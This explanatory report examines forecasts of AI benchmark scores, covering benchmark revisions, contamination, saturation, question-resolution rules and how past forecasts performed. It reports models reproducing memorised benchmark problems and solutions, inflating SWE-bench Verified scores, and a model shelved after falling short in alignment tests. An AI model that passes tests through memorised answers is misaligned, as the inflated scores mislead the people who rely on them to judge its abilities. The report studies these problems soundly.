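Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems through August 12, 2026. Predicting time horizons from training compute, the computing power used in training, requires both figures for the same system, and only seven of the 62 had both. Of the 27 closed systems, which only their developers can run or copy freely, 19 had no estimate of training compute. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no time horizon measured by METR.

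METR's time-horizon programme also supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73 percent). These results share tasks and methods, so one flaw could bias many of them in the same direction. Costa calculates that the results from the audit's 16 sources are as concentrated as if they had come in equal shares from 1.85 sources.

The audit then examines the effect of releasing a new version of a benchmark. In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its measure with version 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured under both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope linking the new figures to the old was 1.206, with a 95 percent interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every time horizon by the same factor. With a slope of 1.206, a model with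 twice another's time horizon under version 1.0 would have about 2.3 times the other's under version 1.1.

METR's own table shows the same stretching between versions 1.0 and 1.1. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. A forecast of 140 minutes for GPT-5 would have been almost exactly right in version 1.0 and about a third too low in version 1.1. A line fitted to the seven models in the table has a slope of about 1.26. METR published the table before its March correction, which may be why Costa's figure is lower.

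Costa, the audit's only author, chose the 62 systems, partly to suit the forecast originally planned. The seven of 62 and the 73 percent therefore describe this sample, not AI testing as a whole. Seven models are also too few to measure the slope precisely. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent departure from 1 would take about 31 models. The slope can also depend on the scale used. For six models tested on both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log-odds but 1.31 in percentage points.

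### Revised results and revised benchmarks

OSWorld tests whether an AI system can do simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI wrote up a survey that had asked people to forecast the best OSWorld score by the end of 2025. It first compared the forecasts with a score of 66.3 percent, but later changed that figure to 72.6 percent. The change doubled the error of a 60 percent forecast from 6.3 points to 12.6.

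The revision also affected bets on the same question on Manifold, where people trade predictions for play money. In the market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, it moved the winning range from 60 to 70 percent up to 70 to 80 percent. The market settled on the higher range on January 17. Its rules had named the survey's organisers as the source for the result, so there was no argument over whose figure to use.

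The traders had already argued over which version of OSWorld the question meant. In July 2025 its makers, XLANG Lab, fixed more than 300 problems in the benchmark and released the result as OSWorld-Verified. One trader pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 26 to 28 percent on the original and about 36 percent on the new version, while the score of an OpenAI agent given 100 steps had fallen from 36 percent to about 31. If those figures are right, no single correction can convert scores from one version to the other. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, replied that the answer should be the best estimate of a score on the original version, and that he might void the question if he had no good estimate.

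Similar confusion arose over *AI 2027*, a published scenario of rapid AI progress that included a forecast for OSWorld. The blog post *Checking in on AI-2027* compared that forecast with scores on OSWorld-Verified. After a reader pointed out the mismatch, the post's writer added a correction but maintained that the two versions were interchangeable.

Even "OSWorld-Verified" isn't a fixed test. Epoch AI found that its makers had changed about 10 percent of the task instructions since the July release. Roughly another 10 percent of tasks use live web pages, so they can become harder or impossible when a website changes. A later Manifold question is void if anyone has "substantially modified" the benchmark, so traders can disagree about whether routine edits count.

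Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, has changed size as well. It had 3,000 questions when Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2,700 in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, and 2,500 in the version that Epoch AI describes. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*, people could earn rewards for finding faulty questions until March 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now lists HLE-Diamond, a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

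Removing bad questions from a benchmark can raise a model's score considerably even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model is marked right on 1,250 of 2,500 questions, or 50 percent. The benchmark's makers then delete 500 questions that had wrong answers in the key, and the model had been marked right on only 50 of those. Its score is now 1,200 of 2,000, or 60 percent.

Organisers can fix the benchmark version in advance. For a question about Cybench, a set of computer-security problems, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) specified the 40 tasks in use in August 2024, regardless of later changes. This works only while someone still runs the old version. METR moved only 14 of 33 models to version 1.1 of its benchmark, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Similarly, a forecast of a new model's score on version 1.0 could not be settled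 if nobody ran the model on that version.

### Contaminated and faulty tests

A score can be easy to look up and still be poor evidence of what a model can do. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves one if its code passes hidden tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

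OpenAI had examined 138 problems that o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems. Some tests, for instance, required a function name that the problem never mentioned. If those 82 problems were unsolvable, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 percent, and the best model had already reached 80.9 percent. Epoch AI thinks the ceiling is higher, citing other estimates that only 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's problems are faulty.

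OpenAI also found contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark problems or their answers. It used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for contamination, in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details that they could have learned only from the original material, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem and its solution when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In at least one of them, the hidden tests required a detail that GPT-5.2 recalled from a later version of the software.

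A question about the best published score on SWE-bench Verified would still have an answer, but a forecaster who expected coding ability to stall could lose because models had memorised more of the test. The OSWorld market had a rule meant to prevent this, under which scores that contamination had substantially raised would be adjusted or disqualified, but the rule did not include a method. A similar rule might disqualify every leading model on SWE-bench Verified.

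Leaving out public problems is an imperfect solution too. Claude Opus 4.6, made by the AI company Anthropic, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on all of METR's tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks of a kind the model does well on, so METR suspects the difference shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

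OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but retracted the recommendation after auditing it. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Some faulty tests reject correct code and others accept incomplete code, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects better coding.

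### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. We may then learn little from a forecast that the next model will score at least 95 percent, because it may be easy to get right.

METR's measure has no top score, but it has too few tasks that are hard for the strongest models. None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Understanding AI reported that METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Forecasts of 8 hours and 50 hours would both be consistent with that interval.

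*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether problems that leading models already solve can help predict new models' ability on harder ones. For each half-year, the researchers selected the problems that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. An AI judge compared pairs of solutions to these problems, all of them correct, and the researchers used its comparisons to predict each new model's ability on harder problems. Assuming instead that new models were as able as the average earlier one gave an average squared error more than five times as large. The test covered 16 models.

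The method worked less well in some earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat that simple assumption in four of the ten half-years tested. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Forecasters would most need a reliable measurement when a new kind of system like this appears. To settle a question this way, organisers would have to name the judge and the comparison models in advance, and the result would be an estimate with some error.

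### One model or the best of many

"What will GPT-7 score?" and "What will be the best score by December 31?" call for different forecasts. The answer to the second question is a maximum over however many models appear. If each new model has a chance q of scoring above 70 percent, and n models appear independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 20 percent, the chance is 49 percent for three models and 89 percent for ten. Companies share methods, so their models' results aren't independent and the true chance rises more slowly with n. The forecaster also has to guess how many models will be released, which someone forecasting a single court case doesn't have to do.

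Luck also tends to inflate the maximum score. If random error moves each score by about two points, the highest score among eight equally able models will be nearly three points too high on average. The record can't fall unless someone withdraws or corrects a score, so "no change" is the lowest sensible forecast.

In practice, a forecast is settled by the best score that somebody has measured and published. Participants in the survey forecast the best result on the seven tasks of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. Epoch AI reports that the organisers settled the question with Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of those tasks, and thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them. The starting score given to forecasters can also be wrong. Binksmith and colleagues told forecasters that the best Cybench score was 35 percent, not knowing that a U.S. government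 institute had already measured 45 percent.

The question also has to define which systems count. The OSWorld market accepted any AI system, including several models working together, and one trader admitted having misread the rule as allowing only a single model. The market also excluded systems that cost more to run than paying a person to do the same work. Another trader noticed that one leading system, which scored 60.76 percent, had no published cost, so nobody could check whether it qualified.

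### Outcomes that never arrive

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend. A forecast of the model's benchmark scores at release now can't be checked. A forecast of OpenAI's best score by the end of 2026 still can, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

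Organisers usually void a question about a model that is never released, but this can distort a forecaster's record. Suppose developers plan ten models, six of which would pass some threshold, and cancel three of the four that would fail. Six of the seven released models will pass, or 86 percent. A forecaster who gave each of the ten a 60 percent chance predicted the overall pass rate correctly, but will look far too cautious when only the released models are counted. As far as is known, GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on alignment, not ability, so its absence could bias the record in either direction.

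It is better to ask separately whether the company will release the model by a certain date and what the model will score if released by then. Organisers mark the second forecast only if the release happens. A proper scoring rule still rewards honest answers to the second question if forecasters can't affect the release.

The Supreme Court also sometimes leaves a forecast without a ruling, as it did when it dismissed three cases in October Term 2024. A dismissal leaves the lower court's judgment in place, so organisers can reasonably count it as an affirmance or void the question, as long as they choose beforehand. Good Judgment Open chose a different rule for *Bost*, under which the lack of a decision would have counted as "No". Dismissals are also rare, public and dated, whereas a benchmark score may never appear because a developer drops a model it never announced or a tester doesn't get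 round to testing one. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model late or skip it because its staff have limited time.

Sometimes the measure a forecast depends on is discontinued. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas by the end of 2025, but OpenAI replaced the rating system in April. In May, Binksmith and colleagues said they would leave two of the four questions unresolved. The question on persuasion stayed unresolved, but the one on chemical, biological and nuclear risks was eventually resolved as "Yes".

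### What developers can influence

Developers can affect a benchmark result through training, timing and reporting. Epoch AI notes that some people's job was to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often listed first when announcing a model. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's creation and had access to all but 50 of its problems and solutions. Outsiders therefore have a reason to prefer results on the other 50, though this access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems it had.

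A company that finishes a model in December can also choose whether to publish its results before or after a year-end deadline. OpenAI published scores for o3 before releasing the model, so organisers had to decide whether scores for unreleased models counted. Binksmith and colleagues rejected o3's reported 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts and their rule allowed only one.

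Developers choose which results to report. Some forecasters expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores because they might suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks. Epoch AI concluded that these forecasters had overestimated companies' reluctance to report such scores.

Nobody in these cases appears to have tried to make a forecast come true or fail, but ordinary commercial motives are enough to influence the result. A good forecaster can take those motives into account, so a strong record may reflect skill at predicting companies' priorities as well as technical progress. Organisers can reduce the influence of commercial motives by using outside testers who keep their test problems private, though a developer still decides when those testers get the model.

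### Writing a question that can be settled

A typical vague question is "Will AI reach expert level on Humanity's Last Exam by mid-2027?" It doesn't specify an AI system, a version of the exam, a tester or a score. Even a question that names its source can be hard to settle. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* relied on Scale AI's leaderboard if that was up to date, and otherwise on a "consensus of reliable sources", but there might not be a consensus. The choice of AI judge also matters, since Scale AI warns that different judges can give slightly different scores.

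A more precise question, opened on December 5, 2026, would be: "What will be the highest HLE-Diamond score on Artificial Analysis's website at noon UTC on July 15, 2027, for a model that the public could use by June 30?" Forecasters would give their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the organisers would score them by quantile loss. This question is narrower because it no longer mentions experts, and someone could answer it well while misjudging how useful AI will be. It also needs rules for the disputes that have come up before. The protocol below follows Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

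| Rule | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|
| Only the 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions in use on December 5, 2026 count | Whether scores on other versions of the exam qualify |
| The tester follows version 5.0.1 of the methodology, with one attempt per question, no tools and the same AI grader | Whether a best-of-five score or one with web search qualifies |
| The public must be able to use the model by June 30, 2027 | Whether a company's early announcement is enough |
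| The figure shown at noon UTC on July 15, 2027 is final | Whether a later correction changes the winner |
| If Artificial Analysis changes the questions, protocol or grader before then, the last score under the old version is final | Whether a change is "substantial" |
| A score counts unless Artificial Analysis has withdrawn it by July 15 | How far to adjust for contamination |
| If Artificial Analysis adds no new model under these rules by July 15, the question is void | Whether a lack of results means a lack of progress |

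## Benchmark forecasts recorded by people and how they did

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The forecasters predicted the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks on June 30 of each of the next four years. Steinhardt's group had built MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022, but the best score was 50.3 percent, roughly what they had expected for 2025. MMLU scores also rose much faster than they expected. Steinhardt then began recording his own forecasts, and the forecasting website Metaculus carried the same questions. Larger exercises followed, including a tournament in 2022, yearly surveys from late 2024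 and a monthly panel of experts from 2025.

### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

Each Hypermind question had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four years. Forecasters gave full probability distributions. The contest stayed open until the end of September 2021, nine months before the first deadline. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
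|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The MATH and MMLU results were far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions. Steinhardt did not score a baseline forecast for comparison. On MATH, the crowd missed by 38 points, and a forecast of "no change" would have missed by 43.

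The 50.3 percent score came from a system called Minerva, which its makers announced on the day of the deadline. The previous best was about 7 percent, so the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier, on June 29.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40 percent chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but he expected his MATH forecast would have missed anyway. Steinhardt also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast MATH with software that had no such limit. The group gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 percent even by 2026.

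On July 17, 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which came out of a one-hour exercise with his research group. A year later, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the best MATH score had reached 69.6 percent. This was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41 percent chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had.

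Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH in 2023 but badly on MMLU, where the result again fell far outside the distribution they had forecast. At one point their median for MMLU was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing systems should give 74.2 percent. One contestant skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

### The tournament of 2022

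The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* lists 80 as superforecasters and 89 as experts. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants first forecast alone, then argued with each other and revised their forecasts until October 31.

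By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
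|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A score can take so many values that any exact one has almost no probability, so the first three rows must refer to a range, most naturally the score reached or anything higher. This probability measures something different from a point error. Suppose two people both forecast a score of 70 percent and the result is 85 percent. Both are off by 15 points, but if one gave a 20 percent chance to a score of 85 or higher and the other gave only 1 percent, the second has much more reason to be surprised.

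An outcome given a probability of 21.4 percent should happen about one time in five, so one such outcome doesn't by itself show a mistake. Repeated results in the same tail suggest bias. For a calibrated forecaster, the probability of a result at least as high as the actual one should average about 50 percent over many questions. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 24.6 percent or less, as the experts did, about 4 percent of the time, and 9.7 percent or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in a thousand times. If all four depended entirely on whether AI progressed quickly, those chances would be about 25 and 10 percent. The outcomes are surely related, so the evidence of bias is modest for the experts and stronger for the superforecasters.

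The tournament is one of the few exercises whose organisers also scored simple baselines. Over all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat either a "no change" rule or a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

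These comparisons cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology as well as AI. The institute explains that "no change" did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. On MATH, however, the experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80 percent and the actual score was higher, so a forecast of "no change" from 50.3 percent would have been much further off. A forecaster could therefore do worse than "no change" over the whole tournament but better than it on AI.

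The two groups had nearly the same overall accuracy despite the gap on AI, so the higher probabilities experts gave on AI questions were not a result of better forecasting skill in general.

An earlier Metaculus tournament used a much weaker baseline, which spread the probability evenly over all the allowed answers. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, commissioned the tournament in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023. About 70 percent of the crowd's forecasts beat the baseline. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores, overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and slightly overestimated economic measures.

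### The survey that OpenAI's o3 interrupted

The AI 2025 survey ran from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025, and had 421 respondents after its organisers filtered the data. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) lists the survey's five benchmark questions. For each, respondents forecast the best score by December 31, 2025, giving a median and, optionally, a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result.

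Four of the benchmarks are scored in percent. RE-Bench gives 0 for each task's starting code and 1 for a solution by human experts, so an AI system can score above 1. The table uses the medians and results that Epoch AI reported. Epoch AI's analysis did not include a baseline, but a "no change" forecast is easy to add as one, using the starting scores shown to respondents.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error of median | Error of "no change" |
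|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | −0.53 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | −25.9 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 | −47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | −48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | −38.7 |

(A minus sign means the forecast was too low.)

The median forecasts beat a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks. Their lead shrinks if "no change" starts from more recent scores. Starting from the 71.7 percent that OpenAI reported for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, "no change" would have missed by 9.2 points, compared with 7.1 for the median. That score did not count towards the answer, but respondents could still learn from it.

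Respondents' forecasts for Cybench were far too low, partly because the organisers gave them an outdated starting score. They expected a rise of 27 points from 35 percent, but the true best score was 45 percent. The same rise from 45 would have given a forecast of 72 percent, still 10 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found that many respondents had only remarked on how hard the benchmark seemed, without extending the existing trend.

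OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. Its reported FrontierMath score of 24 percent was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025.

| FrontierMath forecasts | Best score known at the time | Median forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the o3 announcement | 2% | about 10% | about 30 points too low |
| After the o3 announcement | 24% | about 50% | about 10 points too high |
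| Everyone | | 40% | 0.7 points too low |

The overall median was almost exactly right only because it combined an early group that forecast too low with a later group that forecast too high, so it depended on how many people were in each. The groups were different people, so o3 may not explain the whole gap between them. Part of the later group's error arose because they started from OpenAI's own figure for o3, but the question was settled by Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 did worse.

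The o3 announcement also makes the survey's leaderboard hard to interpret, because 275 of the 413 ranked respondents answered after it had revealed a large part of the answer. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*, is 41st overall but eighth among the 138 who answered before the announcement.

The respondents' 80 percent ranges contained the result about 81 percent of the time overall. The share was 87 percent for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86 percent for OSWorld, 77 percent for FrontierMath and 70 percent for Cybench. There were nearly 700 ranges but only five results, and all the ranges for a benchmark were checked against the same result, so this is much weaker evidence of calibration than 700 separate tests would be. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the seven tasks' estimated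 maximums.

Metaculus also asked the FrontierMath question, and its forecasters could revise their answers all year. In one saved copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median of 15 forecasters was 65.7 percent. A later Metaculus estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4 percent, close to the result of 40.7 percent, so scoring only the last estimate would hide the earlier error.

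*What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024), a Metaculus question about a test of graduate-level science, drew an even closer forecast. The community's final forecast was 87.6 percent, and the result was 87.7 percent. The question opened in March, but forecasters could update until December 31, when the year's best score was probably already public. A fair score would use the forecast from a date chosen in advance, and Metaculus did this for one of its scores, using March 27.

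### *AI 2027* and its misdrawn graph

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave single numbers instead of ranges. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the same writers, divides the actual pace of progress on each measure by the pace they had predicted. A value of 1 means progress was on schedule.

The forecasters estimate that progress ran at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted, though the figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. They sorted 15 predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central. That is a reasonable choice, but they were grading their own forecasts, and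 an outside scorer would want the weights fixed before the results came in.

The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 percent. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, compared with 10.5 for the scenario.

The grade for the forecast of METR's time horizon, here the length of task that an AI model completes 80 percent of the time, depends on which curve counts as the forecast. The forecasters published a graph of its expected growth but drew the curve incorrectly. Actual progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the same April 2025 forecasting model, picked from the runs that matched the scenario's timing.

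The corrected comparison helps in judging the model behind the graph, but a test of *ex ante* forecasts has to use the published curve, because readers could have acted on that prediction. Otherwise, any forecaster with a bad result could look for an error in the original and submit a better version.

### Ajeya Cotra's two sets of forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, answered the AI 2025 survey on December 13, 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, and came third. She reviewed her answers in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and found that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She did not score a baseline for comparison.

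On January 14, 2026, she registered forecasts for the end of that year. Her median forecast for the longest task a model could complete half the time, as measured by METR, was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best measured figure at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. She also expected a score of about 80 percent on the original FrontierMath problems.

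Within two months, she thought her 24-hour forecast was much too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she pointed to Claude Opus 4.6, which had already reached about 12 hours, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. METR's interval for that model was too wide for the measurement alone to show that her forecast was wrong, but she also relied on examples of AI agents completing software projects that would take a person weeks. She doubted that METR could write enough long tasks to measure the year's later models. If it can't, her forecast may never get a precise score.

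Cotra had also chosen ten tasks and sorted them by difficulty. She gave AI about an 80 percent chance of doing each of the five easier tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20 percent chance for each of the five harder ones, for an expected total of five. She checked the tasks on August 13 with help from two AI models, as she describes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks: playing a Pokémon game at a ten-year-old's level and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad. A simple computer game with two hours of play was probably within reach too. Among the harder tasks, she thought AI had met the standard for a publishable mathematics paper "in spirit", though some people doubted that it could explain its results well enough. Planning a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

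She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks is weaker evidence for this, because her own probabilities implied that about three or four would be done with more than four months left. Her conclusion rests more on how early AI completed the mathematics tasks and on her judgement of the unfinished tasks.

### The expert panel and the 2026 survey

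The Forecasting Research Institute has also run a monthly survey since June 2025, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The 339 experts on the panel include leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. For numerical questions, respondents give a median and lower and higher percentiles, so organisers can score the whole forecast once the result is known.

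In one of the first three surveys, the median expert forecast a score of 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50 percent. Of the experts, 23 percent gave a median forecast of 90 percent or more. The question covers the original problems and excludes the harder tier that Epoch AI added in 2025. Cotra expected 80 percent on the same problems by 2026. According to her review, by August 2026 several systems had perfect Olympiad scores and AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, so the experts' forecast of 75 percent already looks low.

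Two of the panel's other questions are about the best result achieved by the end of 2026. Their final answers are not known yet, but each will be at least as high as the best result so far.

| Question | Survey dates | Best before | Expert median for end of 2026 | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Nov. 20–Dec. 20, 2025 | about 7% | 14% | 33% |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | Apr. 20–May 11, 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

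Experts surveyed about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, gave a median forecast of 33 percent for 2030. GPT-5.2 matched that forecast with a score that appeared soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

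A reader's comment below that article gives a reason for caution. The hard set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was four more than the previous record but only two more than those models had solved between them. The experts' median forecast of 14 percent is about two problems, so solving one more problem would have raised the old record to their forecast.

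The time-horizon result came from a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which METR added on May 8, three days before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public. The public's figure was already too low when the survey ended. Anyone who answered in the last three days could have known about the new record, so the organisers would need to score those answers separately, as with o3.

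The AI 2026 survey, which closed on January 25, 2026, covers benchmarks, company revenue, how much AI speeds up research, and public opinion. No interim scores seem to be public. One of its questions, copied in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, is about how fast the time horizon grows rather than what level it reaches. At one point traders put 70 percent on a doubling time below four and a half months. The answer will be calculated by fitting a line to the record-setting models as of December 31, using a method specified in the survey in advance.

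### Were the forecasts biased?

The forecasts of June 2022 and of late 2024 look very different in percentage points. The table below compares them in log-odds.

| Forecast | Months ahead | Forecast | Result | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Hypermind | 9 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 too low |
| MMLU, Hypermind | 9 | 57.1% | 68% | 0.5 too low |
| Cybench, AI 2025 survey | 11–13 | 62% | 82% | 1.0 too low |
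| OSWorld, AI 2025 survey | 11–13 | 60% | 72.6% | 0.6 too low |
| FrontierMath, AI 2025 survey | 11–13 | 40% | 40.7% | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, AI 2025 survey | 11–13 | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, *AI 2027* | about 3 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.7 too high |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, expert panel | 12–13 | 14% | at least 33% | at least 1.1 too low |

Forecasts have been too low more often than too high. Even in the AI 2025 survey, four of the five medians were below the result, two of them only slightly. On this scale, the 2022 miss on MMLU was no worse than the 2025 miss on OSWorld, but it looked worse because Hypermind's distribution was so narrow. Of the 2022 misses, only the one on MATH was unusually large.

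A longer horizon doesn't explain the difference, because nearly all of these forecasts looked about a year ahead and the worst miss came from one of the shorter ones. Prieto also found no link between horizon and accuracy in the Metaculus tournament, but that test was not very sensitive. If Prieto measured the horizon in days, the interval includes a change in score of 0.7 for each extra year, which equals the crowd's average lead over chance. Horizon may still matter for the 2022 tournament, whose participants had to forecast results for 2024.

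The choice of respondents matters. In the summer of 2022, Steinhardt, Metaculus and Hypermind all made forecasts of the same MMLU result, and only Hypermind's crowd was far off. The tournament's experts gave the four AI outcomes 2.5 times the probability its superforecasters did. The AI 2025 survey drew mostly on people who followed AI closely through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. A broader panel might well have given lower forecasts, as the experts did a year later for LiveCodeBench Pro.

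Within the AI 2025 survey, though, enthusiasm about AI did not predict accuracy. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest but were about as accurate. The others scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Differences between people also cannot explain Cotra's record, because she was too high for 2025 and, by her own account, too low for 2026, both times forecasting about a year ahead.

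Her questions did change, since most of those for 2025 were about benchmarks with a maximum score, while a time horizon can keep doubling. The two forecasts in the table that were too high were both for SWE-bench Verified, where o3 had already reached 72 percent and faulty problems may have held scores down. Forecasters seem to have overestimated how quickly models would solve the last problems on a benchmark, and underestimated progress on benchmarks with more room for improvement. This is only a plausible reading, because both high forecasts were for the same benchmark.

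Checking forecasts early also biases the record toward underestimates. If a forecast is for the best score by December, a result in May can prove it too low but not too high. The results for the expert panel's two questions and Cotra's time horizon forecast all come from early checks, so the apparent return of underestimates in 2026 is partly due to the timing of those checks.

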